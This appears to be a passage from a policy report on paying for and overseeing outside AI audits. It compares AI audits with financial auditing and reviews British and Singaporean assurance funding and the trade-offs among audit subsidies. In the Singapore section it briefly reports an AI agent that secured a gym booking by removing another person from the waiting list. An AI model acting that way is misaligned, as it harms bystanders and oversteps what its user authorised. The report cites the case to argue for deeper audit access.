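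An AI board would recruit from the same small group of experts as the firms it inspected. It could choose which audits to inspect shortly before each inspection, so that a stolen list would soon be useless. It could also require auditors to lock their working papers before learning which audits it had chosen. A waiting period for departing inspectors would help too, but it would not have stopped the accounting board employee who leaked lists while still working there.

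### A levy on market value

Companies pay for the board through a compulsory levy, which SEC chair Paul Atkins has said functions as a tax on them. The levy will raise $306 million in 2026, with $280.3 million coming from public companies and the rest from brokers and dealers, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). It funds only the inspectors, so each company still pays its own auditor directly, instead of through a pool like the one in Gujarat.

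Under the formula in the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company's share of the levy is its average market value in the previous year divided by the total for all the companies that pay. Investment funds count at a tenth of their value. If the total were $60 trillion, a company worth $1 trillion would pay about $4.7 million in 2026 and one worth $100 million would pay about $470. Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing. The board's original rule in 2003 set that threshold at $25 million.

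The levy is also easy to collect. An auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that is behind on its payments, and a public company practically needs a clean opinion. A state that required AI audits could use the same method, but it would need another measure of company size because many AI developers are private and have no share price.

### The exemption from control audits

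Sarbanes-Oxley also introduced an audit of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors in its accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Managers must report on whether these controls work, and at larger companies the auditor must also give its own opinion. The internal controls audit is the part of financial auditing closest to the Illinois audit, which also assesses internal controls.

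Small companies complained about the cost. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted those whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million, and in 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in revenue. These companies must still have their accounts audited.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above the $75 million line with those just below it, which could at first postpone the new duties. These companies are much alike, so differences between them should mostly come from the rules. Iliev found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees. It also made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress wanted, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. These results cover the first years, when auditors followed a demanding standard that the board replaced in 2007, and they include the effect of the managers'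 own report.

Later costs look much lower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that audit fees for companies that had recently lost their exemption rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. The first AI audits may likewise be the most expensive, because companies have to write down procedures they have never documented.

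The exemption has costs too. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, looked for exempt companies that had probably reported sound controls when their controls were weak. They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated that companies that failed to fix their controls lost $719 million in earnings, and that shares were overvalued by $935 million because investors didn't know about the weaknesses.

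The last figure is partly a transfer, since anyone who sold overpriced shares gained what the buyer lost. The lost earnings are a better measure of harm, but that estimate depends on the assumption that an audit would have led managers to fix the problems. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that an exemption saves money overall just because it saves the exempt companies money.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports the SEC's estimate that 26.7 percent of companies would become exempt from the control audit. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the plan in its current form, estimates that this is about 1,600 companies and that the number needing the audit would fall by 58 percent. The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies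 to sell shares to the public, but Georgiev considers the evidence for this mixed at best.

The proposal would also exempt any company that has reported to the SEC for less than 60 months, so some of the exempt companies would be very large. One of Georgiev's examples is GE Vernova, an energy business with about 75,000 employees and $144 billion of publicly held shares, which GE spun off in 2024. It already has its controls audited, but the proposal would let it stop until it had reported for 60 months. A similar rule for AI would let a developer move its most advanced work into a new company and avoid audits for five years. Illinois has no such rule, so Calder could not do this there.

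### Four firms and the missing fifth

Until 2002 there were five giant accounting firms. In March of that year prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice, because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. Clients left within weeks, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. Nearly all of its large clients went to Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005.

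In *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), the GAO found that the Big Four audited 98 percent of the more than 1,500 public companies with revenue above $1 billion. Smaller firms audited almost 80 percent of public companies with revenue below $100 million. The Big Four still audit nearly all the companies in the S&P 500. A large company often has fewer than four choices, because one firm may already audit a close competitor and another may sell the company consulting services that its auditor is not allowed to provide.

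With so few firms left, governments hesitate to use their harshest penalties. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed to postpone and eventually drop the criminal charge. A conviction could have left only three large firms. The same problem would arise sooner in frontier AI. If a regulator suspended one of a handful of specialised evaluators, some developers might be unable to get the audit the law required.

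Evidence that concentration raises fees is suggestive but not conclusive. Fees rose sharply after 2002, but so did the amount of work the law required, and the GAO could not show that concentration was to blame. *Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2015) used companies' past choices of auditor to estimate how much they valued being able to hire each of the Big Four. It predicted that if one of the four disappeared, losing that option would cost American public companies $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year, and that weaker competition could add $0.75 billion to $1.3 billion in fees. These predictions come from a model of the market and do not measure what happened after Andersen's collapse.

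Studies disagree about whether competition improves audit quality. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, compared American cities and found that auditors let clients manipulate their earnings more where a few audit firms dominated. Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) made a similar comparison in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* and found that companies had to correct their accounts more often where competition was stronger. Both could be right, since auditors can become lazy without rivals but may be lenient if they fear losing clients to them. The second result gives some support to the worry that AI verifiers will compete on leniency.

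Oversight drove many small audit firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 public clients that left after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On average, these firms had done worse work than the small firms that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a client might fail. A fall in the number of auditors therefore does not always make audits worse, but the market for frontier AI audits lacks the hundreds of small firms that the accounting market could lose.

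### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards that accountants have developed over decades. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes these standards and gets money from a second levy, which the PCAOB collects from the same companies. Because the standards are detailed, an inspector can tell an auditor which rule it failed to apply. An inspector of AI audits could do this for simple checks of promised procedures, but seldom for an expert's judgement of how dangerous a model is. California has already made some use of the accountants' standards by exempting accountants from parts of AB 1405, but those standards contain no test for dangerous abilities.

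Errors in company accounts also share a common unit, so an auditor can add them up in dollars and compare the total with the company's profit, often treating anything above about 5 percent of pre-tax profit as important. AI failures have no common unit, so an auditor cannot add a biased score for a job applicant to a weakness in a filter against cyberattacks. The auditor must instead explain why each failure matters, which takes more words and may reveal more about how the system works than a dollar figure reveals about a company.

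Financial audits also involve different secrets from AI audits. A public company has to publish most of the totals its auditor checks. Last year's sales records lose much of their value to a competitor once the results are out, while a model's weights keep their value for as long as the model can compete.

Finally, American investors have been able to sue auditors under federal securities law since the 1930s. Someone who buys newly issued shares relying on false accounts can claim damages from the auditor that approved the accounts, and the auditor has to prove that it took reasonable care. From decades of such cases, auditors have learned what counts as reasonable care, and insurers can better estimate what a mistake will cost. If Pellworth wrongly cleared Larkfield's hiring model, a rejected applicant would have no equally clear claim against Pellworth, and an insurer would have few past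 cases to use in setting Pellworth's premium. A Big Four firm can absorb an unexpected judgment more easily than a six-person firm can, so the lack of settled liability rules also favours the largest auditors.

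## Public money for AI auditing in Britain and Singapore

A new audit firm must pay for specialists, security and insurance before it can win many clients. Britain and Singapore spend public money to build up such firms, although neither has a general law that requires AI audits. Their governments prefer the word "assurance", which covers audits, tests, certificates and other evidence that an AI system works as intended. Britain has put most of its money into better test methods, while Singapore has concentrated on finding clients for testers.

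### Britain's roadmap

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a British market of more than 524 companies, which employ about 12,500 people and contributed roughly £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Outside auditors make up a fairly small part of this market. DSIT thinks four barriers hold them back: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information, and too little money and cooperation for developing new methods.

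Buyers have trouble judging quality. UKAS, the national accreditation service, had not accredited any of the organisations that offered certificates in AI assurance in 2025. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Skilled auditors are scarce because the work can require knowledge of machine learning, law and the client's industry. Audit firms rely on training their own staff because outside courses are expensive and seldom practical enough. Small firms find it especially hard to attract and keep staff.

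Trade secrets are one reason auditors lack access to information. DSIT also found that some companies have never properly recorded how their systems work, while others don't know what an auditor needs and are afraid of handing over too much. An agreed list of the information required for each kind of audit would help. If Larkfield and Pellworth both knew that a bias test requires the hiring model's scores on a sample of applications, but not its source code, they would have less to negotiate and Larkfield would reveal less. DSIT plans to draw up guidelines of this kind and may later look for ways to enforce them. It did not propose a legal right of access, so a developer can still refuse to let an auditor in.

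To improve quality, DSIT considered whether to vouch for people, methods or firms. Pellworth's employees could earn a professional certificate, or join a register by showing they met a professional standard. Pellworth could get a quality mark for a method, such as its bias test. Or UKAS could accredit Pellworth itself as competent and impartial.

DSIT chose to start with the people who carry out audits, rather than with audit methods or firms. Experts still disagree about how to test AI, so certifying a method could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and the certified method could be hard to update. Certification can also be slow and expensive. DSIT cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many companies stayed out because of the cost.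 Accrediting firms requires settled standards, and AI has few of them.

This choice suits small audit firms better than the alternatives. A six-person firm can hire one qualified auditor, but it can't quickly build the track record and paperwork that accreditors look for. However, a personal qualification does little to address the firm's own conflicts of interest.

Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government launched a consortium in June 2026 to work towards the new profession, in partnership with BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT. Its first tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need, and a survey of the information they require. DSIT allowed a year for this work, so the results should arrive by mid-2027. The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry group, whose members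 include companies with secrets to protect. Taking part makes these companies more likely to accept the guidelines on information, but also gives them a chance to weaken the guidelines.

UKAS is accrediting certifiers for one narrower service, certifying that a company manages its AI according to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025 UKAS listed seven certifiers close to approval, including BSI, Intertek and Schellman, and another twelve were applying. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported in November that BSI was the first to be accredited. These are established certification companies, and the certificate covers a client's procedures without testing its models.

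### Where Britain's £11 million went

The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of checking highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Before then, DSIT signed a contract for £10.5 million before tax with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* also describes it as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract came out of the fund, it used about 95 percent of the money and left £500,000 for other recipients. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies last updated in late July, lists the fund as active but names no recipients.

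DSIT gave NPL the contract without a competition. Its notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), cites "technical reasons" and the lack of a reasonable alternative. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030. Its published targets are at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. The centre could meet both targets without any auditor using its work. A better target would measure how many audit firms adopt its tests, or whether different firms get the same result from the same test. NPL reports on its targets once a year, so its first results are due in 2027.

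Governments have good reason to spend public money on measurement. A small firm could not afford to find out which bias tests work, and if it published the answer, its competitors would benefit too. DSIT's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge divided just over £500,000 among four teams, which developed ways to find and reduce bias in health care, recruitment, finance and higher education. The challenge ended in March 2025 and the solutions are public, so Pellworth can use the one for recruitment when it audits Larkfield.

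But better tests don't pay for Larkfield's audit or Pellworth's secure office. The new centre will give startups expertise and help them pilot their tools, which mainly benefits firms that sell software. In March 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd also pointed to a much larger source of money for assurance startups. Her written answer in Parliament, *New Businesses* (Lloyd, 2026), mentions up to £500 million for the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which backs companies that could become "national AI champions". The unit is unlikely to back an audit firm that has six employees and doesn't aim to lead the world market.

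### Singapore as matchmaker

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), started a pilot in which outside specialists tested AI systems that companies were already using or about to launch. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 companies with 16 testing firms. The systems were chatbots, translators, document summarisers and other tools from ten industries, including banking and health care. The testers examined each finished application, not just its underlying general-purpose model, so most of the work did not require that model's weights.

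Many pairs needed only 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks. They spent so much of this time deciding what to test that most ran just a few hundred test cases, although two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands. A few hundred cases will reveal common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand conversations, 300 independent tests have a 74 percent chance of missing it.

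Ready-made test questions seldom suited a particular application, so people had to write new ones, often with AI's help. Many testers also used AI to mark the answers and found that people had to check its marking. The AI Verify Foundation recommends testing the steps inside an application as well as its output, and considers this necessary for AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to book a gym class in Australia and got the place by removing someone else from the waiting list. A tester who saw only the confirmed booking would have passed the agent. As companies move from chatbots to agents, auditors will therefore need to see more internal logs, which may contain more trade secrets.

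The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This total probably includes the 17 from the pilot, since the latest group contained 13. The firm Asenion tested an agent that helps employers hire, a system similar to Larkfield's. Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that tells junior doctors at Changi General Hospital about treatments and doses.

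In its sandbox, the AI Verify Foundation introduces companies to testers, and each company then chooses one and negotiates the terms. The company and tester run the tests on their own computers because the sandbox doesn't provide a testing environment. Under the rules in the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay between the company and the tester, and regulators see them only if one of the two asks to share them. The participants must publish a case study outlining how the application works, which risks they tested for, and how, but it need not reveal whether the application passed. In the EU's platform audits, by contrast, the public gets the verdict but few technical details.

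These terms suit a company that is worried about a bad result, and other testers can learn from the methods. But a hospital choosing between two chatbots learns very little about which is safer. A competitor might also be more interested in the outline of the application than in the missing results. A programme that uses public money could reasonably also publish whether the company fixed any serious faults the tester found.

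The amount of public money is unclear. In July 2025 the foundation was "working towards" paying part of the testers' fees, with testing in Singapore as one condition, but it gave no amount. Its clearest subsidies are free introductions, guidance and test software. Some testers also worked for free, and the foundation warned companies that these testers might expect a paid contract next time. A large audit firm can give away more tests than Pellworth, and a tester who hopes for a paid contract has a reason to be lenient with the company.

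Singapore's help for companies that buy AI is generous by comparison. Small firms can get grants for up to 50 percent of the cost of AI-enabled products that IMDA has pre-approved, according to Crowdfund Insider's *DBS, Singapore Agencies Expand GenAI Programme to Support SME Digital Transformation* (2026). Letting them claim the same share of the cost of an outside test would be a simple extension. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complains of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing, especially for companies without much expertise or a large security budget.

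In October 2026 the foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. It assesses their technical skills, track record, capacity and finances. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation is free, to keep the barrier to entry low, and firms must renew it after 12 months. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that each firm is accredited only for particular kinds of testing.

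Only one of the five belongs to the Big Four, which do most of the EU's platform audits. The sandbox may have helped the other four, which had all tested applications in it and could show real work. Still, a new firm may struggle to prove its financial sustainability. Applicants must also commit to doing business in Singapore, which may put off a small foreign specialist.

### Three ways to share the cost of an audit

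Suppose an audit costs $300,000, the bottom of the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for their lowest level of assurance. That is 10 percent of annual revenue for a developer earning $3 million and 0.01 percent for one earning $3 billion. The table shows what three kinds of help would do if each developer needed one audit. It leaves out administrative costs and assumes the price of the work stays the same.

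| Arrangement | Small developer pays | Large developer pays | Public pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $300,000 (10%) | $300,000 (0.01%) | $0 |
| Half-price voucher for both | $150,000 (5%) | $150,000 (0.005%) | $300,000 |
| Half-price voucher for the small developer only | $150,000 (5%) | $300,000 (0.01%) | $150,000 |
| Fee capped at 1% of revenue, with the large developer covering the difference | $30,000 (1%) | $570,000 (0.019%) | $0 |
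| Industry pool, with a levy in proportion to revenue | $600 (0.02%) | $599,400 (0.02%) | $0 |

Giving vouchers to both companies wastes half of the budget on one that can easily afford a $300,000 bill. If only the small developer gets a voucher, it still pays 500 times as large a share of its revenue as its competitor does. A 90 percent voucher would reduce the small developer's cost to 1 percent of its revenue, but would cost the public $270,000. One British innovation competition in 2026 also varied its grants by size, though less steeply, paying up to 70 percent of eligible costs for small organisations and 50 percent for large ones.

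With a capped fee, the auditor loses $270,000 on the small client and has to recover it elsewhere. If the large developer can choose its auditor, it will look for one with no small clients and pay $300,000 instead of $570,000. Auditors would then avoid small developers or do less work for them. The EU's reduced certification fees carry the same risk. Cyber Essentials, Britain's basic cybersecurity certificate, avoids most of the problem by keeping the differences small. Under the size-based prices it introduced in 2022, companies with fewer than ten employees paid £300 and those with 250 or more paid £500. That works for a standard questionnaire, but a discount of that size would do little to make a $300,000 audit affordable.

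A pool does the most for small developers, but the more of them there are, the more a large developer pays. If 100 small developers and one large one each needed an audit, the total bill would be $30.3 million, which would require a levy of 0.92 percent of revenue. Each small developer would pay about $27,500, while the large one would pay about $27.5 million, roughly 92 times the cost of its own audit. The large developer could reasonably object, especially if the small developers' products did most of the harm. A government could cap each company's contribution and cover the shortfall, or exempt small developers whose products pose little risk, which would also avoid the cost of auditing them.

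None of these arrangements pays for the developer's own work. Someone at Larkfield has to find the old records, answer questions and supervise access, which may take weeks. A grant could pay for some of this time, and the next audit would be cheaper because the records would already have been found.

Governments can also help more small companies by subsidising smaller audits. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, 100 hours of testing in Singapore would cost $20,000, so the money for one $300,000 audit could pay for 15 such tests. A short outside test is probably enough to begin with for a customer-service chatbot or a simple hiring tool. Frontier developers need a fuller audit than this, but they seldom need a subsidy to pay for it.

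### Secure premises that auditors can share

Protecting developers' secrets has fixed costs for auditors too. Suppose developers will show their models only to auditors with guarded premises, isolated computers and vetted staff, at a cost of $2 million a year. A firm that does 5 audits a year must add $400,000 to the price of each, while a firm that does 50 adds $40,000. If the rest of each audit costs $300,000, the small firm must charge $700,000 and the large one $340,000. The large firm will win nearly every client, even if the small one is better at finding faults. A rule meant to protect secrets can therefore leave developers with only a few large auditors to choose from.

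A shared public facility would remove most of this advantage. Ten small firms with five audits each would spend $20 million a year on separate premises. If one $2 million site could serve them all, the cost would fall to $40,000 an audit, the same as for the large firm. The government could charge that full amount and break even once the site hosted 50 audits a year. In its first year the site might host only 20, earn $800,000 and need $1.2 million from taxpayers. This subsidy in kind would cost less than cash grants, since giving the ten firms enough money to match the large firm's price from their own premises would take $18 million a year.

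Britain's Office for National Statistics already lets approved researchers analyse confidential records, including individual companies' survey returns. The researchers work in a controlled system, staff check their results before anything leaves it, and anyone who illegally discloses the records can be imprisoned. An AI auditing facility could use the same rules, but it would also need powerful processors and staff who could recognise a trade secret in test results.

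Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, provides processors through its Supercharged Sandbox, which gives companies five months in a secure cloud environment to build and test AI systems for finance. NayaOne's *Inside the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026), a blog post from the company that supplies the platform, reports that 132 companies applied for the first round and 23 got in. The sandbox is for developers testing their own products, but an outside auditor could work in the same kind of environment. A shared facility for auditors may also have to turn most applicants away. Officials who choose among audit firms are partly deciding which ones survive, so they should publish their criteria or draw lots among qualified applicants.

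The owner of a shared facility should not compete with its users. The Singaporean company ST Engineering plans to open a centre in 2027 that will check the software in robots, drones and self-driving taxis. Chee reports that it can examine finished software without the source code, which will reassure some manufacturers. But ST Engineering also makes drones and robots, so rivals might not want to send it their new products. The EU deals with this conflict of interest by requiring certifiers to be independent of their clients' competitors.

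Putting many developers' secrets in one building also makes a break-in more damaging. The facility could limit the harm by using separate machines for each audit and deleting everything except the auditor's notes afterwards. The largest models should probably stay on their developers' own computers, where auditors can examine them on site or through a secure enclave. A shared site is more useful for companies like Larkfield, whose models are small enough to move and which have no guarded rooms.

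### Objections to subsidies

Critics of audit subsidies can argue that auditors will raise their prices. This is a serious worry in AI because the skills shortage prevents auditors from quickly taking on more work. Suppose all auditors are fully booked and small developers are willing to spend $300,000 of their own money on an audit. If the government pays half of any bill, auditors can raise the price to $600,000. Developers will still pay $300,000, taxpayers will pay the other $300,000, and the number of audits will not increase.

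That is the worst case, but there is evidence of a weaker effect in a similar market. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that American government spending on research had partly gone to higher pay for scientists, whose numbers could not grow quickly. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research this spending produced could be 30 to 50 percent too high. A voucher for a fixed $150,000 is safer than one for half the bill, because in the same example the price could rise only to $450,000. Setting the fee in advance, as the researchers did in Gujarat, prevents the increase, although a fee that is too low will buy a superficial audit. Training more auditors addresses the cause, which is their short supply, so it should begin before a large voucher scheme does.

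Subsidies can also pay for audits that companies would have bought anyway. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing and that insurers consider it when deciding on coverage. A startup that needs an audit to raise money will probably find a way to pay for one. Scotland has offered small companies and charities vouchers of up to £1,000 towards Cyber Essentials. Because it didn't choose the recipients at random, the number who certified doesn't show how many would have done so without help. The same is true of the 30 applications in Singapore.

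A Dutch experiment provides better evidence, though it funded research instead of audits. In 2004 the government held a lottery for €7,500 vouchers that small companies could spend on work by public research institutes. Economists at the country's policy analysis bureau compared winners with losers and estimated that, out of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project the company would not otherwise have commissioned, one paid for a project it would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused. If $150,000 audit vouchers had the same results, each additional audit would cost the public about $169,000. If only two in ten led to a new audit and the other eight paid for audits that would have happened anyway, the cost would be $750,000.

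The benefits of a single voucher may not last. In a later experiment in Manchester, small companies won £4,000 vouchers by lottery to spend on creative services such as web design. The winners initially introduced more new products than the losers, but the difference disappeared within a year. An audit may have a more lasting effect if it leads a company to keep better records, but that is a guess. If a government limited vouchers to small companies buying their first audit and drew lots when too many applied, it could find out how many additional audits the vouchers produced and whether recipients later bought another.

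When the law already requires audits, a subsidy is unlikely to produce more of them. Its purpose is then to keep small developers in the market, and the government should judge it by whether they stay. Illinois instead exempted small developers, which costs taxpayers nothing but leaves those developers unaudited.

Public money could also keep weak auditors in business. A company that pays only part of the price has less reason to choose carefully, and the cheapest auditor that accepts vouchers may win plenty of work. Singapore could limit any grants to testers it has accredited, and could remove bad ones when accreditation comes up for renewal each year. Accreditation shows that a firm can do good work, but not that it did good work for a particular client. Repeating a random sample of the subsidised tests, as in Gujarat, would check the work directly. At $20,000 a test, repeating one in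 ten would add $2,000 to the average cost.

The hardest problem is keeping auditors independent, because a voucher still lets the developer choose its auditor. If Larkfield can take its voucher to any firm, Pellworth still has to please Larkfield, and taxpayers help pay for a lenient report. Governments also have their own interests. Singapore wants to be known worldwide as a place to test AI safety, and officials who want its scheme to look successful may not welcome a report that a local company's product is dangerous.

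The government can use the subsidy to reduce both kinds of pressure. It could offer the money only to developers who accept an auditor from a randomly ordered list, pay the auditor the same amount whatever the result, and leave the decisions to a body with a fixed budget for several years. In a voluntary system, some developers would refuse these terms and pay full price for an auditor of their choice, but their customers could ask why they had turned down a cheaper audit.
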